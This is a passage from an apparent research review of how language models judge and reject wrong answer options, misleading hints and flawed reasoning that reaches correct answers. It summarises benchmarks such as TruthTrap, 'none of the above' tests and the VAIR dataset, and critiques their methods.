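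The failures clustered at the middle step, where a model must connect the conditions of the question to the right part of the text or data. Tang and colleagues call this the integration bottleneck. In their account, models usually understand what a question is about and can usually complete the last step. On tasks about meaning, the models overlooked restrictive words such as "except" and "unless", and accepted statements that were true in isolation but false under the conditions of the sentence. A model given the coffee rationale might likewise parse the passage correctly but lose track of whom the finding applies to.

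In other tasks, models failed at the middle step in different ways. With tables, they matched the question to the wrong row or column and then accepted a distractor based on the same misreading. In calculations, they accepted the result of an incomplete equation. When a question lacked information needed for a comparison, they assumed it instead of rejecting the option.

Partial truths also misled models when they solved problems themselves. One IELTS question asks for a speaker's main reason for supporting the expansion of a park. The speaker mentions the benefit of noise reduction first but puts more emphasis on community wellness. Qwen and GPT-4V wrongly answered "noise reduction".

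### How well the experiment supports the claim

The biggest limitation is that the experiment, as described, shows models only wrong options, so, like the test by Ahn and colleagues, it can't measure how often models reject right ones. Two models that each reject 60% of the distractors would get the same score, even if one would accept 95% of right options and the other only 45%. The first model's d′, a measure of how well it tells right from wrong, would be about 1.9. The second's would be about 0.1, which is close to guessing.

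It is also unclear what the rationales looked like. The official explanations give reasons against the wrong options, for example that an option misreads a chart, so a judge shown one would only have to agree with it. The discussion of models "accepting invalid rationales" implies that the rationales were instead arguments for the wrong options. In that case it is unclear who wrote them, because Tang and colleagues ruled out having language models do it. This is a serious gap, since the result depends heavily on how persuasive the rationales were. A smaller problem is that the researchers describe labelling distractors across all 10,576 questions, although some, such as the 150 GRE numeric entry questions, have no answer options.

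The word "independence" is too strong. Tang and colleagues base their claim on comparing a chart of the distractor results with the charts for solving. If solving and rejecting were independent, a model's solving score would not help predict its ability to reject. To test this, they would have needed to check whether better solvers among many models were also better at rejecting. A drop from one score to the other doesn't show independence, because every model could drop by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same. When Yang and Wang made such a comparison with mechanics problems, the two abilities were related.

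Differences between the measures could explain part of the weakness at the middle step. When models were solving problems, Tang and colleagues often scored this step by intersection over union, which divides the amount of text that both the model and the reference selected by the amount that either selected. A model that marks three equally long sentences when only one is relevant scores one third. For the last step, they often used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A conclusion that lacks one crucial condition can still look very similar to the right one. Their description doesn't make clear whether they used the same measures for distractors. If they did, the middle step would have looked worse partly because its test was stricter.

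In one discussion of the solving results, the last step trails the first by 20 to 30 percentage points across all task categories, with accuracy of 42% to 65%. The middle step is therefore not the only weak point. This doesn't contradict the distractor results, since the two experiments measure different things.

Some of the solving scores are surprisingly low. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-5 got 33.9% of GRE numeric entry questions and 31.1% of GMAT problem-solving questions right. One of the numeric entry examples asks for the smallest of three consecutive odd integers that add up to 111. GPT-5 solved nearly all the school-level word problems in the study by Zhang and colleagues, so it can probably solve most questions of this kind despite these scores.

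One possible explanation is that the experimental settings cut some replies off before the model reached an answer. Tang and colleagues list a line break among the signals that end a reply, along with a limit of 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A calculation set out over several lines could therefore have been cut short. This would affect reading questions less because they need less working, and GPT-5 did score 87.1% on GRE reading. If the same settings applied to the distractor test, some verdicts may also have been cut off.

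There are inconsistencies in the reported numbers too. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on the intermediate steps, which means that they trained the existing models further on a small set of examples. Their text and their table of results give different scores for the trained models:

| Model and test | Before training | After, in the text | After, in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, GRE numeric entry | 30.1% | 38.1% | 45.6% |
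| Llama 4 Scout, GMAT problem solving | 22.5% | 29.5% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-VL-Max, GRE numeric entry | 28.1% | 35.1% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Max, GMAT problem solving | 25.6% | 31.6% | 41.5% |

Training helped in both versions, but the gain in the table is roughly twice as large. ESTBook has discrepancies like these and no record of false rejections, so it is better evidence for the kinds of mistakes models make with distractors than for how often they make them.

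### Prompts that make a model look before it answers

Tang and colleagues also tried to fix the middle step by making models do specific work before answering. For reading questions, a model had to quote the relevant words from the passage before interpreting them. For other tasks, it had to identify grammatical signals such as contrast words, check each equation before calculating, or match the question's terms to the table. The results below compare these prompts with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

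| Required first | Test | GPT-4V | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote the evidence | GRE reading | 77.8% → 93.5% | 87.1% → 90.4% | 69.3% → 84.1% |
| Identify the grammar | GRE text completion | 79.5% → 84.2% | 73.4% → 78.1% | 61.0% → 76.7% |
| Check the equations | GRE numeric entry | 38.0% → 55.4% | 33.9% → 62.1% | 25.0% → 48.7% |
| Match text to table | GMAT integrated reasoning | 13.8% → 59.7% | 16.0% → 71.9% | 15.0% → 69.4% |

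Every score rose, some by a large margin, but not all the starting points are reliable. Claude Sonnet 4's 15.7-point gain on GRE text completion is measured from 61.0%, which is Llama 4 Scout's score in the fine-tuning table. The main results give Claude 75.5%, which reduces its gain to 1.2 points.

These scores measure how often the models answered correctly. They don't show whether the models became better at rejecting wrong rationales. Tang and colleagues do report fewer partial-truth errors when models quote the evidence first, but they give no counts.

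The benefit may not carry over to judging. Someone solving the coffee question has to find the relevant sentence, and quoting it in full shows the condition about smoking. But a judge receives a rationale that already contains an accurate quotation. If the judge only checks that the quoted words appear in the passage, the instruction to quote evidence may even make the rationale look better supported. A better instruction would be to copy the whole sentence and list its restrictions. To find out whether that works, researchers would have to test it on sound and unsound rationales and report the error rate for each.

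### True hints that lead to wrong answers

*TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of a misapplied truth by testing models on the same question with and without it. The benchmark contains 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, in Farsi and English. Each question has four options, an explanation that supports the right answer and a hint that is true but misleading. Two annotators checked the explanations and hints against Wikipedia.

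One question asks which country the first wife of the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh came from. The explanation identifies her as Josephine, a Swiss student whom he married in 1914. The misleading hint is that he married Margaret Egert, a German student, in 1931. As with the coffee passage, the hint doesn't meet a restriction, in this case the word "first" in the question.

Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, answered each question under several conditions. The table shows their accuracy in English.

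| Model | Question only | With hint | With explanation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 58.3% | 24.5% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 57.4% | 44.0% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0% | 26.4% | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0% | 17.0% | 98.5% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 46.7% | 21.9% | 97.8% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.9% | 19.1% | 97.7% | 90.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 44.6% | 18.8% | 97.5% | 77.2% |
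| Command R7B | 36.5% | 15.6% | 93.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.0% | 15.5% | 92.9% | 57.3% |

On average, the hint roughly halved the models' accuracy, from 48% to 23% in English and from 48% to 25% in Farsi. In English, the models chose the hinted option 67% of the time with the hint and 23% of the time without it.

GPT-4o appears the most resistant, but its reported results probably contain a copying error. Its English results with the hint are identical to its Farsi results without the hint, both overall and in all ten subject categories. Its Farsi accuracy with the hint, 40.8%, is still the highest of the nine models.

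Following the hint isn't always a failure of logic. The models often didn't know the answer, and the prompt introduced the hint with "Here is a piece of information", which suggests it is relevant. A person who knew nothing about Jamalzadeh except that he married a German might also choose Germany. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses in the first place.

The last column is more informative about reasoning because the models had all the information they needed. Claude and GPT-4o did as well with both texts as with the explanation alone, so the hint no longer misled them. Llama's accuracy fell by more than a third, from 92.9% with the explanation alone to 57.3% with both texts. Even this test is easier than the coffee example, since the explanation directly supports the right option, while a reader of the coffee passage has to apply a condition.

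Shafiei and colleagues also asked the models whether each hint, shown on its own, was true, false or uncertain. The models labelled fewer than half of the English hints true. Yet hints that a model had labelled false or uncertain changed its answers more often than hints it had labelled true. A model that can't verify a fact about Jamalzadeh's marriages probably lacks the answer to the question too, so it has little information that would contradict the hint. This explanation is simpler than supposing that models follow statements they disbelieve.

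The models had to reply with only the number of an option. We can therefore infer little from the results about models that reason at length before answering, which may be more likely to notice a word like "first".

### Arguments for right and wrong answers

TruthTrap measures how misleading information affects the answers that models choose. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) measures how plausible a given answer seems to people and models after they read a short argument for or against it, which is closer to judging. It also covers right answers, which the ESTBook test leaves out.

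Palta and colleagues took 100 questions from two commonsense question sets, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA, and used the right answer and one distractor for each. GPT-4o wrote a rationale for and a rationale against every answer. People and 17 language models then rated the answers from 1, "impossible", to 5, "very likely". The researchers showed the raters the supporting rationale, the opposing one or both, and compared these ratings with ratings given without any rationale. They collected 3,000 new ratings from people and 13,600 from models.

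One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer is the bedroom. The supporting rationale is that a bedroom is private and quiet, while the opposing one is that many people share their bedroom. Both statements are reasonable, but neither adds any evidence about the person in the question. The opposing rationale relies on assuming that this person shares a bedroom, which is only a possibility.

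Supporting rationales raised people's ratings of distractors by almost half a point and models' ratings by 0.8 to 1.0 points. Opposing rationales had a larger effect, lowering people's ratings of right answers by 1.1 to 1.4 points and models' ratings by 1.1 to 1.7 points. A rationale's length made almost no difference.

OpenAI's models generally reacted more strongly than the others. Palta and colleagues suggest that these models may favour text by GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. Unlike the models, people rated right answers slightly lower when shown a supporting rationale, possibly because arguing for something obvious makes it seem less certain. However, the ratings without rationales came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of participants may also explain some of the drop.

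Rating an answer higher after reading a good argument for it can be reasonable, because common-sense questions rarely have a single possible answer and the argument can remind a reader of a circumstance they hadn't considered. But a judge should still rate right answers clearly above wrong ones. The table shows the gap between the average ratings of right answers and distractors, calculated from the published averages.

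| Questions and raters | No rationale | Supporting rationale | Both rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA, people | 1.76 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Social IQA, OpenAI models | 1.73 | 1.11 | 0.96 |
| Social IQA, other models | 1.08 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| CommonsenseQA, people | 1.94 | 1.05 | 1.46 |
| CommonsenseQA, OpenAI models | 2.06 | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| CommonsenseQA, other models | 1.24 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

When every answer came with an argument in its favour, the gap shrank by more than a third in all six rows. The judges that Cai and colleagues tested showed no clear loss of this kind. Part of the shrinkage comes from the rating scale, because an answer already rated above 4 has little room to rise. The averages don't show how much the ratings of individual answers overlap, so they can't be used to calculate d′.

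Adding the opposing argument did not restore the gap between the models' ratings of right answers and distractors. It brought the ratings of distractors back down, but it lowered the ratings of right answers by at least as much. People recovered about half of the lost gap on CommonsenseQA and none of it on Social IQA. Giving a judge both sides may therefore do little to help it recognise the right answer when both sound equally reasonable.

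## Being asked to reject: eliminating options and saying that none is right

A student can do well on a multiple-choice exam without establishing that any answer is wrong. One of the options is always right, so the student only has to find the one that looks best. Rejecting an option is a different ability, because it requires a standard that doesn't depend on the other options.

### Four tasks from one question

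Suppose a model must answer an exam question about which conclusion the passage on coffee and heart attacks supports. The following numbers show how plausible each option is to the model, on an invented scale from 0 to 1.

| Option | Plausibility |
|---|---|
| A. Among non-smokers, coffee drinkers had fewer heart attacks | 0.9 |
| B. Smokers benefit from drinking coffee | 0.7 |
| C. Coffee prevents heart attacks by lowering blood pressure | 0.4 |
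| D. Among non-smokers, coffee drinkers had more heart attacks | 0.1 |

When asked to choose the best option, the model picks A and gets full marks. When asked to judge B on its own, a model with an acceptance threshold of 0.5 accepts it. If the examiner replaces A with "None of the above", the model has to reject B, C and D, and B alone is plausible enough to make it fail. When asked why B is wrong, the model may correctly answer that A fits the passage better without giving the actual reason, which is that the passage limits the finding to people who don't smoke.

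A threshold of 0.8 would solve the problem here, but on a harder question the right answer might reach only 0.6 and be rejected. Choosing works in both cases because it only requires ranking the answers to each question, while rejecting requires a threshold that works across questions.

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* that "pick the best answer" is too rigid a goal. Their alternatives include elimination scoring, in which the test-taker crosses out wrong options until unsure, and asking models to justify their choice.

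Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much models gain from having only a few options to compare. They merged the options from five questions about the same passage into one list of 20 and had the model choose an answer to each question from it. A model that recognises the right answers should do just as well with the merged list, as long as no other option on it also fits. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with right answers to unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well as in the ordinary format, so the length of the list did not cause the drop. Much of the weaker models' ordinary score therefore depended on having few plausible wrong options to rule out.

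### Giving reasons against an option

*Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2023) tests whether models know why options are wrong. For 1,200 reading questions from graduate admission exams, crowd workers wrote one sentence per option explaining why it was right or wrong. Other workers then tried to match each sentence to its option, and 3,828 of the 4,800 sentences passed this check.

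These sentences became the answer options of new questions, each asking why one original option was right or wrong. The four options for each new question were the reasons written for the original question. After checking that people could answer the new questions, Kawabata and Sugawara kept 3,003 of them, 785 about right options and 2,218 about wrong ones.

| Questions | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
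| Original exam questions | 80.3% | 91.5% |
| Why the right option is right | 90.0% | 93.0% |
| Why a wrong option is wrong | 59.1% | 78.9% |

The best model was about 20 points behind people on reasons for eliminating an option, but only 3 points behind on reasons for selecting one. The eliminating questions contained more negation, which could have made them harder to read. To rule this out, the researchers dropped the question text and had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, match each option to its reason. It chose the correct reason for 89.7% of the right options and 31.5% of the wrong ones, where guessing would give 25%.

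This contrast probably exaggerates the difference in understanding, because a single habit could raise one score and lower the other. A model that always picked the reason for the right option, perhaps because that reason fits the passage best, would score 100% on right options and 0% on wrong ones.

When Kawabata and Sugawara added reasons against the wrong options to the original questions, InstructGPT's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 66.0%, whereas adding reasons for the right option raised it to 91.4%. The prompt labelled both kinds of reasons "Rationale", so InstructGPT may have treated objections to an option as support for it.

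When a question has only two options, identifying the wrong one also identifies the right one. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, used this to test elimination on science and common-sense questions. On all four datasets, GPT-3.5 and every version of LLaMA-2 and Falcon they tried were less accurate at naming the wrong option than the right one. The two strategies also sometimes gave conflicting answers. On one dataset, GPT-3.5 chose the same option as correct 97.6% of the time when it repeated the task, but when asked for the wrong option, it named the other one only 86.0% of the time.

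Some smaller models did worse than chance at elimination, so they must often have named the right option when asked for the wrong one. That is a failure to follow the instruction, and it may or may not also reflect weak reasoning. Balepur and colleagues suspect that training text contains many explanations of why right answers are right and far fewer of why wrong answers are wrong. The gap between choosing right answers and eliminating wrong ones narrowed as models grew, and both studies predate today's reasoning models.

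### Taking the right option away

If the right answer is missing from the options, a model can't assume that the best one is right. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the right answer in thousands of exam questions with "None of the other answers". The table shows accuracy for six of the 16 models they tested on the English version of MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

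| Model | Original questions | Right answer replaced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that many models had been recalling answers instead of reasoning. But GPT-3.5 scored 9%, far below the 25% it would get by guessing, so it must have been avoiding the new option. They note that exams often offer such an option and that it is seldom right, so a model could learn to avoid it from that pattern alone.

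They also measure robustness by the percentage of its original score that a model loses, so a model that guessed every time would lose nothing and count as fully robust. On this set, Llama 2 7B ranks third of the 16 models by this measure, although its final score is barely above chance.

One of the remaining options may also be acceptable once the official answer is gone. For *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a clinician reviewed 100 medical questions in which "None of the other answers" had replaced the official answer, and the researchers kept the 68 for which it was clearly right. The larger exam study used only an automatic filter for unsuitable questions, so some of the answers it counted as wrong may have been defensible. Accuracy still dropped on the 68 checked questions, even though the models reasoned step by step. DeepSeek-R1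 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4% and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%.

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *WiCkeD*, replaced a random option with "None of the above", which was then the right answer to some questions and a wrong answer to others. They left a question unchanged if removing its best option might make the second-best one right. Across 18 open models, accuracy fell by 7.2 to 19.7 points, and by about 12 on average.

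With four options, this method removes the right one from a quarter of the altered questions. A model that scores 75% on the originals and never chooses "None of the above" would lose about 19 points. Qwen2.5-7B, which lost the most, fell from 74.7% to 54.9%. The comparison is rough because some benchmarks have more than four options, but we would expect a loss of that size from a model that hardly ever chose "None of the above".

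Models that handled the missing answer well did not always rank highest on the original test. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), models' original scores correlated at 0.990 with their new scores when the researchers added "All of the above", but at 0.869 when they used "None of the above".

A model can also work out the right answer and then fail to reject the options that contradict it. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave models school-level word problems whose answer options were four numbers and "Something else". In one version, "Something else" was always right. Human evaluators checked the models' reasoning separately from the option they chose.

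| Model | Reasoning correct | Chose "Something else" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.7% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 54.0% | 2.0% |

GPT-3.5 solved four fifths of the problems but chose the right option for only a sixth of them. Song and colleagues describe cases where a model gets the right number, doesn't find it on the list and keeps recalculating to match one that is listed. GPT-4o benefited from wrong calculations, because a wrong number usually isn't listed either and can lead the model to choose "Something else" correctly by luck. On a set of deduction problems, GPT-4o chose the right option 83.7% of the time but reasoned correctly in only 41.8% of cases.

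### How newer models do

Recent models lose less accuracy than older ones when the right answer is removed from the options. GPT-3.5 failed to identify 91% of the MMLU questions whose right answer was missing. When Eltahir and colleagues removed the right answers from reading questions and offered "none of these" as an option, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered only 10% wrongly, even with its extended reasoning off or at a minimum, although the questions differed from those in the older test. In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, a January 2026 summary of their work, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco likewise report much smaller drops in accuracy for recent models trained to reason, and find that model size predicts little. GPT-6-Astra rejected all 30 of the impossible mechanics problems that Yang and Wang gave it.

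Progress is uneven, however. The open models that Eltahir and colleagues tested still chose an answer to 34% to 56% of the reading questions that had no right option. How often models reject every option also depends on the subject and the distractors. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models given lists without a correct choice picked "none of the above" for 93% to 100% of lists filled with random options, and for 79% to 88% of lists with plausible distractors from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the share was only 7% to 37%.

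### How the request moves the threshold

All these tests included an option for rejecting the others. In *When All Options Are Wrong*, Góral and Wiśnios (2024) instead gave models simple addition problems with only two options, both wrong sums. They counted a reply as correct if it said that neither option was right or gave the true sum. One version of the prompt added "The answer may not be in the options", and another added "You must choose exactly one option".

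| Model | No added sentence | "May not be in the options" | "Must choose exactly one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54.7% | 99.0% | 88.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.0% | 88.1% | 12.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.7% | 21.7% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The sums were equally easy in every column, and Gemini solved all of them when one option was right. Its rise from 14% to 88% therefore came from rejecting the options more readily, not from better arithmetic. But the effect of adding a sentence to the prompt is hard to predict. Llama rejected more often even when told that it must choose, and GPT-4o rejected less often after the hint. Fifty human volunteers also missed some of the sums without a right option, spotting only about two of the three, though they got almost every ordinary sum right.

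A model can also object more or less readily when asked about one thing at a time instead of many. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, 2026) had six judge models check 500 AI conversations against 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's published rules for its models. The judge models checked each rule in a separate request and also checked the whole list at once. A conversation that breaks any one rule fails the whole list, so the verdict on the list should match the strictest of the separate verdicts.

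With two rules, the verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations, and with all 57, in 40% to 80%. The judges were almost always more lenient with the full list. In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI gave a dose and said it would probably try melatonin. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against regulated advice, but none when it checked the whole list.

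When the judges had to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one, their overall verdicts agreed almost perfectly with their verdicts on the rules, so they were not failing to combine them. Instead, their judgments of the individual rules changed. Going through the list this way reduced the conflict with the separate checks for three judges but increased it for two, including Haiku 5.5. Training worked better for another judge, Gemma 4 31B, whose rate of conflict fell from 71% to 38%.

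This study measures consistency, not accuracy, so the lenient verdicts may sometimes be the better ones. False objections add up over separate checks, as they do over the steps of a long proof. If each of 57 rules had an independent 2% chance of drawing a false objection, 68% of flawless responses would receive at least one. Many of the largest shifts were on style rules such as "Be warm", which a judge may apply too strictly when it considers nothing else. What a rule requires can also legitimately depend on the other rules.

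Still, some of the lenient verdicts are clearly wrong. In one example from Liao and colleagues, a user asked whether their family would be better off if the user died, and the AI answered yes. The judge, Olmo 3 32B, objected when it checked only the rule against encouraging self-harm, but found no violation when it checked the full list of rules. Liao and colleagues also cite *RubricEval* (2026), in which Pan and colleagues found that judges did better when they checked criteria in separate requests.

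### More rejections or better judgement?

A prompt that tells a model to look for errors may improve its judgement or only make it reject more options. Góral and Wiśnios didn't test their added sentences on questions with a right option, so their results don't show which happens.

Eltahir and colleagues counted both wrong answers and wrongful refusals. They removed the right answers to two of every five reading questions and compared two formats. In the pooled format, the model chose from the merged list, and the option to answer "none" appeared only in the instructions. In the other format, each question had four options, one of which was "none of these". The table gives the results for four models, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates. d′ measures how well a model tells whether the answer is present, and a higher c means it declines more readily.

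| Model and format | Answered, none right | Declined, one right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, pooled | 16.7% | 20.3% | 1.8 | +0.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, printed "none" | 10.3% | 18.0% | 2.2 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, pooled | 27.8% | 14.4% | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, printed "none" | 12.0% | 27.0% | 1.8 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, pooled | 69.8% | 4.6% | 1.2 | −1.1 |
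| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, printed "none" | 24.2% | 16.4% | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, pooled | 92.2% | 2.1% | 0.6 | −1.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B, printed "none" | 55.3% | 8.7% | 1.2 | −0.7 |

For Gemini 3.6 Flash, almost all of the change was in the threshold. It wrongly answered fewer questions but wrongly declined nearly twice as many, and its d′ hardly changed. The printed option reduced wrong answers for all 11 text models in the study and increased wrongful refusals for all but Gemini 3.8 Flash.

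The other three models in the table also got better at telling whether the answer was among the options. The printed option may not be the cause, because those questions had four options instead of 18, which makes a missing answer easier to notice.

Yang and Wang's experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the request, because it kept the mechanics problems the same and changed only the form of the reply. The effect again depended on the model. Claude Opus 5 got better at telling sound problems from impossible ones, while Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.5 rejected more impossible problems but solved fewer sound ones.

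## Wrong reasoning that ends in the right answer

A judge that only compares a rationale's final answer with its own will accept wrong reasoning that ends in the right answer. This shortcut still usually works. Suppose that of 100 solutions, 50 are sound, 45 contain a mistake that leads to a wrong answer, and 5 contain a mistake but end in the right answer. If the judge's own answer is right, comparing answers gives 95 correct verdicts, and the judge wrongly accepts the other 5 solutions. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) calls flawed reasoning with a correct answer the most critical case. It also argues that a model that can't tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to judge the reasoning reliably. But Sun and colleagues built a test in which the shortcut fails, and found that knowing the answer isn't enough either.

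### The VAIR dataset

VAIR stands for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". The dataset contains 1,001 flawed solutions to mathematics problems from GSM8K, the harder MATH set and ProcessBench, a newer collection whose answers models are less likely to have memorised. There are four kinds of flaw. The invented examples below all use this question: Ann has 3 boxes of 4 pencils and gives away 5, so how many are left? A sound solution is 3 × 4 = 12, then 12 − 5 = 7.

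| Flaw | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 258 | The question no longer says how many pencils Ann gives away, but the solution still subtracts 5 |
| Shuffled steps | 259 | 12 − 5 = 7. 3 × 4 = 12. The answer is 7 |
| Missing step | 228 | 3 × 4 = 12. So 7 pencils are left |
| Circular argument | 256 | The number left must be 7, because 7 is the number that remains |

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the circular arguments, with instructions to sound authoritative and avoid real arithmetic. The other three kinds came from editing a valid solution or its question. Sun and colleagues then checked every item by hand.

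None of the four flaws is a wrong calculation or a wrong formula, such as adding the edges of a box to find its volume. The missing-premise items also fit the dataset's name poorly, because a question that omits how many pencils Ann gives away has no right answer. A judge that tries to solve it should notice this. These items resemble the faulty questions that Ahn and colleagues collected.

Two control sets reuse 861 of the problems, one with sound solutions and the other with solutions whose reasoning and answer are both wrong. A judge that only compared answers would score 100% on both controls and, leaving aside the missing premises, 0% on VAIR.

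The prompt has the model act as an expert teacher and mark a student's homework from 0 to 3. A 3 means everything is correct, a 2 allows minor errors, and a 1 is for significant errors such as logical leaps. A 0 is for work that has nothing correct in it or uses invented premises. Six worked examples follow, including a shuffled solution that gets 1 and one with invented premises that gets 0. None has a missing step or a circular argument as its only fault.

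Only a score of 3 counts as accepting a solution. When the models marked a VAIR solution down, they usually gave it a 0 or 1, so trivial deductions seem to have been rare. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave 19.9% of the solutions a 2.

### What nine reasoning models accepted

Sun and colleagues tested nine reasoning models at high reasoning effort. Every model solved at least 94.7% of the problems, accepted at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and rejected at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. Scores on VAIR were much lower and varied widely.

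| Model | VAIR solutions rejected |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |

The other four models, GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored between DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5 solved nearly all the problems, so most of the flawed solutions it accepted must have been to problems it could solve.

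To test whether models rejected the wrong-answer solutions because of their writing style, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash write 240 new ones that imitated the wording and layout of the sound solutions. Five models still rejected 88.8% to 99.6% of them, so style explains little of the difference.

A bigger problem is that the wrong-answer solutions also contain different mistakes from those in VAIR. They have arithmetic slips, wrong formulas and misread questions, while VAIR has gaps, disorder and empty arguments. The drop from 97% to 52% may therefore come partly from the right answer and partly from flaws that are harder to see or easier to forgive. Sun and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the right answer, but they base this on the models' reasoning traces and internal activations rather than on these scores.

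The models caught most circular arguments. Many had trouble with shuffled steps, and all did poorly on missing steps. They did worse on problems from MATH than on those from GSM8K. Scores on the ProcessBench items were similar to scores on older items of the same difficulty, so memorised answers probably don't explain the scores.

For three open models, the paper gives exact rejection rates by type of flaw:

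| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 93.7% | 88.3% | 100.0% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 17.2% | 50.0% |

The researchers also gave the open models a shorter, stricter prompt with instructions to mark a solution incorrect if the reasoning contained gaps, leaps, invalid steps or invented premises, even when the final number was right. The models still did much worse on VAIR than on sound solutions.

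### Models trained to score steps

Process reward models should be less vulnerable, since they score each step. Sun and colleagues tested three of them, along with Jev, a model that grades the whole solution at once. The four models accepted 79.3% to 89.8% of the sound solutions and rejected 69.5% to 93.8% of those with wrong answers, but they rejected only 41.6% to 67.8% of those in VAIR.

Rejection rates again depended on the type of flaw, with the four models rejecting 74% to 91% of the circular arguments but only 18% to 49% of the solutions with a missing step. When Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted a VAIR solution, the lowest score it gave any step averaged above 0.8, about the same as for a sound solution. The cut-off was 0.5, so a slightly stricter threshold would probably still accept most of these solutions.

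Scoring steps one at a time may be part of the problem. A deleted step has no score, and each remaining step may look fine if the model pays too little attention to what came before it. Sun and colleagues also suspect the training labels. Developers often label a step automatically by having a language model continue the solution from that point many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can fill a gap or put steps back in order, so a step that follows a gap still gets a good label. No one has tested either explanation directly.

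### How people did on the same task

The human study recruited 195 US adults with at least a secondary education and used only GSM8K problems, to suit the participants. Each participant solved three problems and graded nine solutions, all to different problems, using the same marking scheme and examples as the models. They could use calculators but not AI, and they earned $10 plus ten cents for every correct item.

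The participants solved 80.8% of the problems. They accepted 83.1% of the sound solutions and rejected 80.3% of those with wrong answers and 74.5% of the VAIR solutions. They were therefore 6.3 percentage points less accurate at judging VAIR solutions than at solving problems, compared with a gap of at least 11 points for Claude Fable 5 and at least 43 for GPT-5. However, they performed close to chance on missing steps.

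This gap is an average. Nobody graded a solution to a problem they had also solved, so the study doesn't show how often people accept bad reasoning about a problem they can solve themselves.

People also rejected more sound solutions than any of the nine models did, which suggests that part of their advantage comes from a stricter threshold. The table gives d′ (ability) and c (threshold; more negative means more lenient), calculated from the published rates. The values for the first three models are based on the range of acceptance rates for sound solutions across all nine.

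| Judge | Sound accepted | VAIR accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 90.5–96.6% | 74.8% | 0.6 to 1.2 | −1.2 to −1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 90.5–96.6% | 48.4% | 1.4 to 1.9 | −0.9 to −0.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5–96.6% | 16.6% | 2.3 to 2.8 | −0.4 to −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 79.3% | 32.2% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| People | 83.1% | 25.5% | 1.6 | −0.1 |

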